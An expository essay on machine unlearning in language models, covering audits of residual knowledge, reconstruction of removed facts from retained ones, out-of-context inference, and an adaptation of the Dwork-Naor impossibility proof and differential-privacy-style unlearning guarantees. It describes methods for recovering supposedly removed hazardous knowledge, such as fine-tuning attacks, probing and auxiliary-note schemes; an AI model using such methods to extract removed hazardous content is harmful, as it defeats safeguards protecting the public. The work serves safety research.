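Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained models to resist this kind of probing, with partial success. On a benchmark of news articles, the score for knowledge of the removed articles fell from 63.7 to 40.1. After brief fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set, it rose to 45.3, compared with 49.5 for the best of the other methods. A score for leakage across 64 sampled answers fell only from 96.4 to 80.6.

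Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure in bits how much information remains after unlearning. Their Y is whether a passage belonged to the forget set, a yes-or-no variable that carries at most 1 bit. They train one simple classifier on the original model's final hidden states and another on the unlearned model's, require the two to agree, and count the information about Y that they share as residual. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits, representation misdirection 0.08, and retraining without the forget set 0.002. The measure correlated more strongly with the success of fine-tuning attacks than did a standard test of whether text was in the training data (0.60 against 0.41 for Llama).

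Representation misdirection looks good in this audit, but Deeb and Roger recovered most of what it had supposedly removed, and Reisizadeh and colleagues found that it leaked heavily under their probes. The audits probably measure different things. Scrambling hidden states can make a forgotten passage hard for a simple classifier to recognise while leaving its content recoverable by more elaborate means. Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound and leave the weights themselves to future work. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that information remains, but a low one is only weak evidence of removal.

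### Facts that follow from other facts

Historical dates suit Deeb and Roger's definition because each can change without affecting anything else, but many facts are connected. Suppose a model stores three facts about an invented family: Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, and Camila's child is Wyatt. A developer removes the third. Anyone who extracts the other two from the model can deduce it, and weights that hold those two have mutual information with the third. To bring that mutual information to zero, the developer would have to remove at least one of the other two facts as well.

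Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) call this deep unlearning in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, which is also the source of the example. They start from a set of rules, such as that a husband's child is also his wife's child. The deductive closure of a set of facts is everything that one can derive from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A method deeply unlearns a fact if the fact is not in the closure of what the model retains. There is usually more than one way to do this. In the example, the developer could remove either the fact that records Camila's marriage or the one that records who Wyatt's father is. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets to remove. Neither their definition nor mutual information determines which of these a developer should choose.

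Wu and colleagues' dataset has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing some facts from others. They taught it to four models, the largest with 8 billion weights, and tried to remove 55 facts one at a time by four methods. Gradient ascent could remove a single fact with little damage. Removing a fact deeply, so that it could not be deduced from the remaining facts, was much harder because it could mean removing more than ten others. They set a lower bar, which was to remove at least 80% of some minimal set of facts that would block the deduction, though removing 80% may not block it. Even then, the best combination of method and model kept 77% of the other facts on average.

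Wu and colleagues' rules are cruder than real inference. A husband's child may have a different mother, so the two retained facts make it likely, but not certain, that Wyatt is Camila's child. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) allow for this uncertainty with real facts and a judge that weighs evidence. They took 200 facts from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia, that each of two models knew, and applied five unlearning methods. They then collected related facts that the unlearned model still affirmed, with its confidence in each, and had OpenAI's o4-mini rate from 0 to 5 how well these supported the removed fact. On a sample of 50, o4-mini's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

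For example, one model became very uncertain whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still gave the firm as famous for Brookfield Office Properties, and that company as the owner of Brookfield Place, so the judge could infer the missing fact. When Wei and colleagues counted such inferences, the measured effect of unlearning fell by at least 20% in most settings, and by over 30% in more than half of them. When a model kept over 80% of its answers about neighbouring facts, the supporting facts mostly survived too.

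So a developer could try to remove the supporting facts as well. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested this on two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts from the Harry Potter novels. Suppose the target is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The model may know that Arthur is the father of both and Molly the mother of both. Either parent is enough to connect the two children, so removing one fact about Arthur and one about Molly breaks both connections and leaves the other two facts alone. Wang and colleagues search the model for such connections and choose which facts to remove so that every connection breaks and the model's total confidence in the removed facts is as low as possible. If the model is less sure of Ginny's parents than of Ron's, they remove the facts about Ginny's parents.

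Gemma's results with gradient ascent show why this matters. The table's "paths weakened" column runs from 0 (no effect on the supporting paths) to 1 (every path broken), and its "neighbouring facts" column gives the share of unrelated nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

| What Wang and colleagues removed | Paths weakened | Neighbouring facts | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
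| Nothing | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| The 100 target facts | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| The targets and all supporting facts found | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The targets and the cheapest cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

Removing everything blocked the deductions but ruined the model's reasoning, although its score on general-knowledge questions barely changed. The damage to Qwen was much smaller. It kept 71% of neighbouring facts when Wang and colleagues removed everything and 75% with the smallest cut. The compromise becomes harder to maintain as the number of targets grows. On Qwen, the average effect across five methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200.

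Any such method also depends on finding the paths. Wang and colleagues raised the number of verified paths they found in Gemma from 828 to 1,376 by decoding names from the model's intermediate layers as well as from its answers. A search of a reference graph built from the novels found 2,794.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

In these experiments, someone else deduces the fact from premises that the unlearned model supplies. A model can also make such deductions itself during training, so a fact can enter the weights even if no document states it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and unknown cities with names like "City 50337", one of which was Paris. They left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of the unknown city and added noise to the distances, so no single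 statement identified it. When asked to name the unknown city, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also answer questions about its country and food.

If City 50337 had been Lagos, the distances and the weights would both have differed. The weights therefore had mutual information with the fact that City 50337 is Paris, which a search of the documents for "Paris" would not have found. The inference seems to have happened during training, because GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead. In another task, models saw only single coin flips and had to learn each coin's bias. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4.

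These conditions were favourable because each city had about 5,000 statements devoted to it, whereas hints about a real withheld fact would be scattered among unrelated text. The models also did poorly on more complicated hidden structures. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in a way that mattered for safety, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two.

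Later experiments extended the finding to other kinds of inference. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o first learned descriptions of invented chatbots and could then infer which of them had produced sample replies in its later training data. It could do this only for some behaviours, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) notes that models trained to always choose the risky option could sometimes describe themselves as risky. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in that century. None of these experiments involved hazardous knowledge, but they do mean that filtering out every document that states a fact does not show that the fact is missing from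 the weights.

### Skills

Deeb and Roger exclude skills from their test. They give the example of coding, which they see no good way to divide into independent parts. If an attacker fine-tunes a model on some programming exercises and it then solves others, the result doesn't show whether the fine-tuning uncovered a hidden skill or taught a new one.

The definition has a deeper difficulty with skills, because mutual information requires an answer that could have been different. The World Health Organization could have begun in 1949, but 37 × 48 must equal 1,776. Someone who knows arithmetic has no uncertainty about the product, so for them every model has zero mutual information with it, even a model that always answers correctly. For someone who knows no arithmetic, the answer is uncertain, but then any model that can multiply holds the information, and the only way to remove it is to remove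 multiplication. Derivable facts raise the same problem, because they are not uncertain to anyone who starts with the premises.

The exclusion affects what the 88% figure covers. To get independent questions, Deeb and Roger dropped items from the hazardous-knowledge benchmark that tested a skill, such as working out which inputs make code return a given value, and items that resembled one another. They deliberately used strict filters, which kept only 785 of 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, although most of the rejected questions would probably not have harmed the test.

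Dangerous expertise usually includes both facts and skills. A person has to measure or look up the temperature at which a particular strain of virus grows best, and a developer could sensibly promise that the weights do not contain it. Working out why a culture has failed is a skill that takes ordinary biology and practice in diagnosing experiments. The definition gives no meaning to a promise that this skill is absent, because nobody can say what the weights would have been if the skill had a different answer.

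## Whether the impossibility proof applies to a released model

Even if a developer meets Deeb and Roger's definition perfectly for one fact, so that nobody can learn anything about it from the model's weights alone, someone could still work the fact out by combining the weights with other information. Dwork and Naor's adversary does much the same with a published table and an insider's message. Their proof covers almost any useful release computed from data, so it may also cover a trained model.

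Nobody appears to have published a version of the proof for language models. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It compares AI safety with the failure of early attempts to anonymise records, but does not apply the proof about Dalenius's goal. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) connects the impossibility result to fairness between groups, not to the removal of knowledge. The version below follows the 2010 proof directly, with a model in place of the database release.

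### A vault code and a rowing club

Suppose a museum's vault opens with the code 1874. A contractor's report containing the code ended up in a language model's training data, and the developer has since removed the code so thoroughly that having the weights doesn't make it any easier to guess. The training data also included a local newspaper's archive, from which the model learned that the town's rowing club began in 1874. The developer had no reason to remove that fact, so the model can still state it.

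A developer removes a vault's four-digit code from a model, but the model can still give the year a rowing club was founded. A thief with a note that reads "the code is the rowing club's founding year" asks the model for the year and opens the vault. His simulator has the same note but no access to the model. If the club is equally likely to have been founded in any of the 128 years from 1800 to 1927, the simulator has a 1/128 chance of opening the vault on the first try. Someone with the model but not the note has a 1/10,000 chance. Access to the model therefore raises the thief's chance from less than 1% to certainty, even though the developer removed the code.

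### From a database to a model

Each part of the 2010 proof has a counterpart in this story.

| Part of the proof | Counterpart for a model | In the vault story |
|---|---|---|
| What everyone knows in advance (D) | Public knowledge | Codes have four digits, and the club began between 1800 and 1927 |
| The database (DB) | The full training data, including the forget set | The contractor's report and the newspaper archive |
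| The method of release (San) | Filtering, training and unlearning | Everything the developer does before release |
| The useful answers (w) | Facts that users can get from the model and could not predict | The founding year |
| The breach (y) | The removed item | The code |
| The auxiliary information (z) | What the adversary has from other sources | The note |

The secret can be a code, a temperature or a page of instructions rather than a fact about a person, because the proof's checking procedure can accept any of these. The procedure can also accept more than one string. If several sets of instructions would open the vault, the insider can hide whichever one he has.

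Longer secrets take more unpredictable answers to hide. A four-digit code takes 14 bits to write down. With an extraction error of 0.001, the theorem requires 62 bits (3 × 14 + 20) of answers that the adversary could not predict. That is 31 four-option multiple-choice questions on which the adversary could otherwise only guess at random. A page of instructions that takes 10,000 bits needs about 30,000 bits of answers, or 15,000 such questions. But if the adversary already has all the instructions except one setting, the insider only has to hide that setting.

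Language models make mistakes, and they may answer the same question differently if someone rewords it. The fuzzy extractor handles this in the same way as the noise an agency adds, provided that the adversary's answers mostly agree with the insider's. The insider can also choose questions that the model answers reliably.

In the theorem, the insider writes his note knowing the data and the method of release but not the exact release. With an open-weight model, he can download the weights first, which makes his job too easy. He could XOR the vault code with a 14-bit hash of the weights file, and anyone with the same file could undo this. A file of random numbers would work just as well. If Dalenius's goal has to hold against notes written after seeing the release, it rules out publishing any unpredictable file, even a useless one, and the failure has nothing to do with what the model teaches.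 Dwork and Naor's ordering gives the more informative result, because an insider who has not seen the release can anticipate its contents only if it is useful. He could write the note about the rowing club without seeing the release, and it would work equally well with the developer's next model or any other model trained on the same newspaper.

### What the weights reveal to someone who has the note

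The rowing club note leaks a little about the code, cutting the possibilities from 10,000 to 128, or from 13.3 bits to 7. The founding year serves as the pad, and its 7 bits of uncertainty are too few to fully hide a 13.3-bit code. *Dual-Source SPIR over a noiseless MAC without Data Replication or Shared Randomness* (2025), a paper on retrieving records privately, has a lemma that bounds such leaks. If the pad falls δ bits short of full randomness and shares at most ε bits with everything else involved, the padded message reveals at most ε + δ bits about the secret. Here ε is 0 and δ is 6.3, so the bound equals the 6.3 bits the note reveals.

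A longer pad fixes this. Suppose the code is 7025, which is not the founding year of any club. The model can output the founding years of four of the town's clubs, which end in 4, 1, 6 and 3. Beforehand, every combination of last digits was equally likely, whatever the code. The insider subtracts each of these digits from the matching digit of the code, adding 10 where the result is negative, and gets 3962. He then writes a note telling the reader to add 3, 9, 6 and 2 to the four last digits and ignore any tens. The thief does this and gets 7025. The simulator, who has 3962 but not the founding years, still finds all 10,000 codes equally likely.

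Write Y for the code, W for the weights and Z for the note. Then

I(W; Y) = 0 and I(Z; Y) = 0, but I(W; Y | Z) = H(Y)

The last term is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the code to someone who already has the note:

I(W; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | W, Z)

The note alone leaves the code as uncertain as before, so H(Y | Z) equals H(Y), or 13.3 bits. The weights and the note together determine the code, so H(Y | W, Z) is zero and the difference is the full 13.3 bits. A model can therefore meet Deeb and Roger's definition exactly, and someone with the right note can still recover the whole secret from it.

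The identity is standard. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses a similar XOR example to show that two things can jointly carry information about a third when one of them alone carries none. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) calls this synergistic information, which emerges only when both sources are present. In its example, one place holds a bit XORed with a random bit, another holds the random bit, and together they give one bit of synergy.

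A developer therefore cannot find this problem by inspecting the weights. Even a perfect method for reading everything a model stores would find four founding years and nothing about a vault. Deeb and Roger's attack would also find nothing, because it looks for leftover traces of the removed fact and there are none. Removing the four founding years would not help for long, since another insider could use other facts, as in Maria's town.

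### The argument in four premises

The transfer depends on four claims:

1. The adversary can learn something from the model that he does not already have.
2. The removed item is hard to guess.
3. The promise covers every adversary, whatever auxiliary information he has.
4. The adversary has the same access to the model as other users.

If all four claims are true, and the model supplies enough unpredictable facts to hide the removed item, then some auxiliary information lets an adversary get the item with the model but not without it, and the developer's promise is false. Each claim is open to challenge.

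### Facts that a library could supply

If the code had been 1948 and the note had named the World Health Organization, the simulator could have found the year in an encyclopaedia, and the model would have added nothing. Much of what people learn from language models is also on public web pages, so this objection rules out a large share of the facts an insider could use. In the theorem's terms, whatever anyone can look up belongs to D, and only answers that someone who knows D cannot predict count towards the min-entropy.

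But the insider needs only 62 bits, and a model is likely to supply that many from sources the adversary cannot easily consult. The bits might come from a newspaper archive that is not online, or from conclusions that appear in no document, like the identity of the unnamed city that GPT-3.5 inferred from distances in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment. To keep the promise this way, the developer would have to show that no adversary could learn even a few dozen unpredictable bits from the model.

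A stronger objection is that a model can be very useful without containing anything that a good library lacks, because it saves people the search. The theorem measures usefulness by what people could not have predicted, so saved time does not count. Whether such a model adds anything then depends on how long the simulator may spend in the library. With a year he might match the thief, but with an afternoon he probably could not. Semantic security limits the simulator to efficient computation, but "efficient" means only that the work grows no faster than some polynomial, so the definition cannot distinguish a year from an afternoon. A developer who relies on the library has to choose the time allowed, and the promise is then about speed or effort rather than knowledge.

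Glukhov and colleagues include the comparison with outside resources in their measure of risk. They record how confident an adversary is in the right answer to a hazardous question before and after consulting the model, and count only the difference. Their adversary is a smaller language model, so the only outside resource in this comparison is the knowledge the smaller model already stores.

### Hazardous knowledge that is partly public

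A removed item may already be partly public. If a newspaper once printed the first two digits of the vault code, only 100 codes are left, and the simulator has a 1/100 chance of guessing the right one. The model can still raise the thief's chance to 1. As more of the code becomes public, the simulator's chance rises and the model can add less. Once the whole code is in print, the promise that the model adds nothing is true but useless. Scientific papers already give many steps of most hazardous procedures, so a promise of removal can only concern the steps that are still hard to find.

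Ordinary partial knowledge, which nobody had to supply deliberately, is also auxiliary information. For example, *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that someone who can already narrow a problem down to a few options could still use a model treated with its unlearning method to identify the right one.

An item may instead be easy to work out with the model and hard without it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that this limits the use of unlearning to control capabilities, because models can reconstruct a removed capability from what they retain. When the model makes an item easy to work out, μ, the theorem's term for the chance of a breach with the release alone, rises and the guaranteed gap shrinks towards zero. The theorem then proves very little, because it is about a careful developer whose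 model gives nothing away by itself. The item is still exposed, since anyone with the model can get it without a note.

### Whether the note's author could have sent the secret

An insider who knows the vault code could tell the thief directly, just as Maria's insider could have revealed her diagnosis. If he and the thief both own the same unpredictable book, he could also make the pad from the book instead of the model. For notes of this kind, the objection is right about the practical risk. Many other things could have served as the pad, and removing the model would not keep the insider's secret.

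However, the author of a note doesn't have to know the secret. Suppose a retired guard never learned the vault code but remembers hearing that the museum's director had used the founding year of the director's rowing club. He tells the story in a pub. He could not have sent the code itself, because he doesn't know it, and a history of the club would not mention the vault. His story links the code to the founding year, and the model supplies the year.

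People also create such halves by accident. In an example from Data Responsibly, a collection of university course materials, a professor writes an article in March saying that 202 of the 3,005 first-year students at a university come from families earning over $1 million a year. In April a colleague's article reports 201 of 3,004. Neither article reveals anything about a particular student, but anyone who knows that John dropped out at the end of March can infer that his family earns more than $1 million. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* treats an attack as fully specified only if it includes the adversary's resources, such as personal details that a sibling or co-worker would know.

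The theorem doesn't distinguish between retained facts, because any unpredictable fact can go into a pad. It applies equally to a model that keeps the whole of virology and one that keeps only old cricket scores, although a half-informed virologist would get much more from the first. A developer therefore can't use the proof to decide which neighbouring facts to remove. Experiments on deduction are more useful for that, but there are still few of them. Wang and colleagues point out that two standard benchmarks for unlearning, TOFU and MUSE, don't test whether the removed item can be reconstructed from related knowledge.

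### Allowing for what the adversary already knows

The proof still applies if the developer promises only that people will learn nothing from the model about the removed subject beyond what they could find out with the knowledge they already have. This promise is the same as Dalenius's goal, because the simulator in Dwork and Naor's proof also has the adversary's auxiliary information. In the vault story, the thief and the simulator both have the note, but the thief still does far better because the note is nearly useless without the model.

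*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes that no observer should be able to infer anything from a model's outputs about the information contributed by the removed data, "beyond prior knowledge". The wording resembles Dalenius's goal, but the definition counts only what the removed data contributed beyond the retained data. The rowing club's founding year comes from the retained newspaper archive, so the model passes even though the thief opens the vault. The definition escapes the impossibility proof only because it narrows what counts as a contribution, and the phrase about prior knowledge plays no part.

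### Whether users and adversaries have the same access

Everyone has the same access to an open-weight model. A company that hosts its model could treat users differently, for instance by refusing harmful requests or watching for suspicious ones. These measures don't help against the thief, who asks only when a rowing club was founded. A local historian would ask the same question, and the answer is harmless in the hands of anyone who doesn't have the note. *LLM Censorship* (2023) proves the related result that a filter cannot always verify that an output is permissible without knowing what transformations the user can privately apply to it.

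To treat the thief differently from the historian, the company would have to know something about them, not about their questions.

### Four ways out

A developer who accepts the argument can still make a truthful promise by making the model less useful, separating the people who may use it from everyone else, changing the comparison, or limiting the adversaries that the promise covers.

The proof relies on the model teaching people facts they could not have predicted. A developer can remove such facts, though this makes the model less useful. The absolute guarantee returns only if the model teaches nobody anything unpredictable, which would be impractical for a product. Removing some of these facts may be worthwhile if they are the ones most likely to combine with what people already know.

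Two theorems about machine learning describe the trade-offs of such cuts without using auxiliary information. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) considers someone who sends a service a processed version of their data, such as features of a photograph, so that the service can do one task and learn nothing else. It measures usefulness by how much the features improve the best guess at the task's answer. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, the service can also guess some other attribute better by about the same factor. That attribute can be almost a copy of the answer, so the theorem is in its own way as contrived as the XOR note. The proof works because the requirement to learn nothing else covers every attribute, just as Dwork and Naor's works because Dalenius's goal covers every adversary.

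Stadler and colleagues therefore proposed a second, weaker definition, which counts as leakage only what the features reveal beyond what the answer to the task would reveal by itself. If the data determine the answer exactly, the person can meet this definition by sending only the answer. If the answer is uncertain even given all the data, as when people disagree about whether a face is smiling, only random or constant features meet it perfectly, so any useful features reveal more than the answer would.

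The other theorem concerns image generators. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), ε measures how far an unwanted concept survives removal, γ measures the damage to neighbouring concepts, and κ measures how entangled the concept is with its neighbours. For a positive constant L, every removal method must satisfy

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

If κ/L is 0.2, perfect removal does at least 0.2 damage to the neighbours, and removal with ε at 0.5 does at least 0.1. The results of thirteen methods were consistent with this bound. Its limits differ from those of the transferred proof. Only the note connects the vault code to the rowing club, and the two are not entangled in any ordinary sense, so under a bound like this, the developer could remove the code without harming the club's history.

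The recipient of an encrypted message has a key that an eavesdropper lacks. Published statistics have no counterpart to that key, but a developer can introduce a similar distinction between users of a model by checking who they are. For example, approved laboratories could get a login for a model that retains advanced virology, while the public gets a model without it. The login would then serve as the key. The developer could even publish the extra weights in encrypted form and give only approved laboratories the means to decrypt them.

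The protection covers only what stays behind the login. If the public model still answers questions about rowing clubs, the thief with the note can still open the vault. To restore the absolute guarantee against the public, the developer would have to put every unpredictable fact behind the login, which would leave the public with nothing useful. Vetting is better suited to the accidental combinations that worry people in practice, because the developer can keep behind the login the knowledge that a half-informed person would most want to combine with their own.

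A login is also a worse key than a cryptographic one, because somebody may steal it or an approved researcher may pass on what they learn from the model. The proof also applies in full to the approved researchers, any of whom might have a note. Another idea is to publish a model that reveals hazardous knowledge only when the prompt contains a password. A participant in the discussion of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the hazardous information would clearly still be in the weights, even if nobody managed to extract it. The model's safety would depend on how hard the information is to extract, and fine-tuning has often made extraction easy.

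Dalenius's goal compares having the release with not having it, but the developer can instead compare the released model with another model. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) adapts semantic security to test whether an adversary can distinguish the unlearned model from a control model. In the vault story, the natural control is a model trained without the contractor's report. It would give the same founding year, so the thief would do equally well with either model, and the developer could truthfully promise that the report made no difference.

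*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, signed by Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork, Naor and others, discusses a method that predicts a person's ethnicity from their name and where they live. The prediction changes if the person moves to another neighbourhood, so they argue that it concerns a statistical relationship and not the person. They conclude that "it is not a privacy compromise, it is science." As with the smoking study, this reasoning fits a person's record much better than it fits hazardous science.

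The remaining option is to say which adversaries the promise covers. *The Boundary Between Privacy and Utility in Data Anonymization* does this, arguing that Dwork's result, read literally, would make anonymisation hopeless, although people publish anonymised data at acceptable risk. It considers adversaries who, for each possible record, either know it for certain or give it a probability of at most d. If d is 0.01, this limit alone would not exclude the thief, because he gives the code 1874 a probability of 1/128 before he consults the model. A stricter class of adversaries must also treat records as independent, which excludes him because his note links the vault to the rowing club.

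*Achieving Dalenius' Goal of Data Privacy with Practical Assumptions* (2017) instead requires every adversary to have at least a certain amount of uncertainty, b, about the data as a whole. It also stresses that Dwork's proof mainly rules out releases that leak nothing, not releases that leak a little. That understates the proof, in which the adversary's advantage is close to 1, so allowing a small leak would not help against an unrestricted adversary. Protection therefore depends on the uncertainty assumption, which cannot easily single out the thief. Suppose the data consist of the vault code and the four clubs' last digits, with 26.6 bits of uncertainty in all. The thief, who has the note about adding 3, 9, 6 and 2, is left with 13.3 bits. So is a harmless person who has looked up the four founding years but has no idea of the code. Any value of b therefore excludes both of them or neither.

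Later releases of information can also invalidate assumptions about the limits of an attacker's knowledge, which is why *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls such assumptions very brittle. If a developer has published a model's weights, a promise that depends on one would have to hold despite every document, leak and newer model that appears for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the weights.

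## Comparing the model with one that never saw the data

The developer can compare the released model with one trained without the contractor's report. The promise that the report made no difference to the thief then doesn't depend on what he already knows. Differential privacy uses a similar comparison to protect people who take part in surveys.

### One person's record

Dwork and Naor credit the definition of differential privacy to Dwork and Frank McSherry, who were responding to cases like Terry Gross's, where a data release harms someone who isn't in the database.

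Formally, a randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ by one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

The probabilities come from the random choices that K makes, such as how much noise it adds. Either database can be the larger one, so the inequality holds in both directions. If ε is 0.1, including a person's record makes any output at most about 10.5% more likely. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork suggests values of ε such as 0.01 or 0.1, or sometimes ln 2 or ln 3, which allow a factor of 2 or 3. She calls the choice of ε a social question.

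She gives the example of a survey with an embarrassing yes-or-no question. Each person tosses a coin in private. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they toss again and answer yes or no according to the result. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3. An agency that holds the true answers can do better by adding noise to the total. One person changes a count by at most 1, so with ε at 0.1 the noise only has to be about 10 people, which hardly matters in a count of 10,000.

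Differential privacy still lets people learn what a study finds. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives a version of the smoking example in which a study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premiums of a smoker called Mary. Her premiums would have gone up even if she had stayed out of the study. The finding may also help her by persuading her to quit. Differential privacy ensures only that her own record adds almost nothing to either effect.

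Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, restate the promise in terms of what the insurer believes. The insurer starts with any beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule in two separate ways, once on the published results and once on the same results treated as if the agency had replaced Mary's record with a blank. Replacing one record changes each probability in Bayes' rule by a factor of at most e^ε. The rule divides one such probability by another, so the probability the insurer assigns to any conclusion differs between the two cases by a factor of at most e^(2ε), or about 1.22 when ε is 0.1.

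A before-and-after comparison of beliefs works for an adversary who already has everyone's record except Mary's, though it fails in general. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) calls him a "strong adversary". He could have found the link between smoking and cancer in the other records, so he can learn something new only from Mary's.

### The same promise for a trained model

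For a model, the counterpart of the database without Mary's record is the training data without the forget set. Write D for the training data, S for the forget set, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. The reference model is A(D∖S), which the developer would get by training from scratch on everything except S. The definition that Neel and colleagues proposed in 2021, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set it out, requires that for every set R of possible models

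Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

This is called (ε, δ)-unlearning. Because training involves chance, the definition compares the probability distributions of the possible models rather than two particular models. A developer who retrains from scratch without S, or who filtered S out before training, meets the definition with ε = δ = 0.

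The term δ allows for rare failures, and it has to be very small. Suppose an unlearning procedure retrains the model properly 99% of the time and releases the original model the other 1%. It still satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give a similar example for databases. A procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record meets the corresponding definition with δ = 1/n.

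### Why auxiliary information does not help

An adversary has auxiliary information z and wins if he learns a secret. The proof has three steps.

1. Fix the secret, the contents of z and any coins that the adversary will toss. Whether he wins now depends only on which model he receives. Let R be the set of models with which he wins.
2. By the definition, the chance that the unlearned model is in R is at most e^ε times the chance that the reference model is in R, plus δ.
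3. This holds for every secret, every z and every sequence of tosses, with the same ε and δ. It therefore also holds on average over all of them.

So

Pr[adversary wins, given the unlearned model and z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[adversary wins, given the reference model and z] + δ

Here z can contain anything, and the adversary can have unlimited computing power. An insider who has read the whole of D, including the forget set, may have written z as a one-time pad. The adversary may also fine-tune the model, since that is one way to use the weights to reach an answer. Step 2 works because two random objects that are hard to tell apart in this sense stay so however anyone processes them, as Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) state in *The Unseen Threat*.

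Dwork and Naor's attack fails against this promise because the adversary with the reference model, unlike their simulator, can also use the pad.

Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is one in a million, and the developer has removed the vault code. Someone without a clue to the code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it with the reference model, so his chance with the unlearned model is at most 1.12 in 10,000. If he has a clue that leaves 128 possibilities, and the reference model can't narrow them further, his chance is 0.78% with the reference model and at most 0.86% with the unlearned one. The thief who only needs the rowing club's founding year already has a 100% chance with the reference model, so the inequality doesn't limit his chance with the unlearned model.

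The promise also covers an insider who uses a hash of the published weights as his pad, if we treat him and the thief as a single adversary. The two would have done the same with the reference model and succeeded just as often.

### An adversary who kept the original model

The proof needs z to be independent of the random choices made in training and unlearning. If z includes the model from before the removal, the adversary knows how the random choices in its training came out, and the probabilities in step 2 no longer apply to him. Saved answers from that model can cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

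*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* builds its definition, computational unlearning, around this adversary. It takes the form of a game:

1. The adversary chooses the training data. The developer trains a model on it and gives him the model.
2. The adversary chooses the forget set.
3. The developer makes two more models, one by unlearning and one by training from scratch without the forget set, and hands them over in random order.
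4. The adversary says which one is the unlearned model.

A method passes if no efficient adversary does noticeably better than a coin toss at telling its output from a model that never saw the data. No deterministic method can pass when training is random, because the adversary can run the method on the original model and check for an exact match with the model he was given. Several published methods are deterministic, including some that come with certificates.

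The adversary can often win without an exact match, because an unlearned model's answers tend to stay closer to the original's than a retrained model's do. The paper tested four methods on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Its adversary picked the right model more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and every time when the forget set was a whole class of 5,000 photographs. One of the four methods was certified, but with 1,000 photographs to forget, the adversary identified its output every time at all the noise levels tested.

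An adversary can tell the two models apart without recovering what the developer removed. The adversary in this game chose the training data, so he already has the forgotten photographs. The result matters most for people who ask a company to delete their data, because the difference between two versions of a model may show what changed. The paper cites earlier work in which attackers who had the weights of both versions recovered the deleted data. The exception is less interesting for hazardous knowledge, since someone who has the original model can simply ask it. Developers therefore have to remove such knowledge before the first release.

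A developer might try to win the game with differential privacy, by keeping the original model and adding enough noise to its answers to hide any forget set, but this would make the model useless. The adversary may choose all of the training data as the forget set, so the model's answers would have to look like those of a model trained on nothing. The paper notes that this argument covers noise added to answers and may not cover noise added during training. It also suggests that if the adversary never had the original model, a certified method with a tight enough bound may be sufficient.

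### What the reference model still knows

All of these guarantees cover only what the forget set added to the model. Mary's premiums rise even without her record, and a model can likewise contain knowledge of a subject without being trained on the removed documents. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, the forget set was half the photographs of one CIFAR-10 class. A classifier trained from scratch without them still labelled 90.5% of them correctly, because it had learned what the class looks like from the other half.

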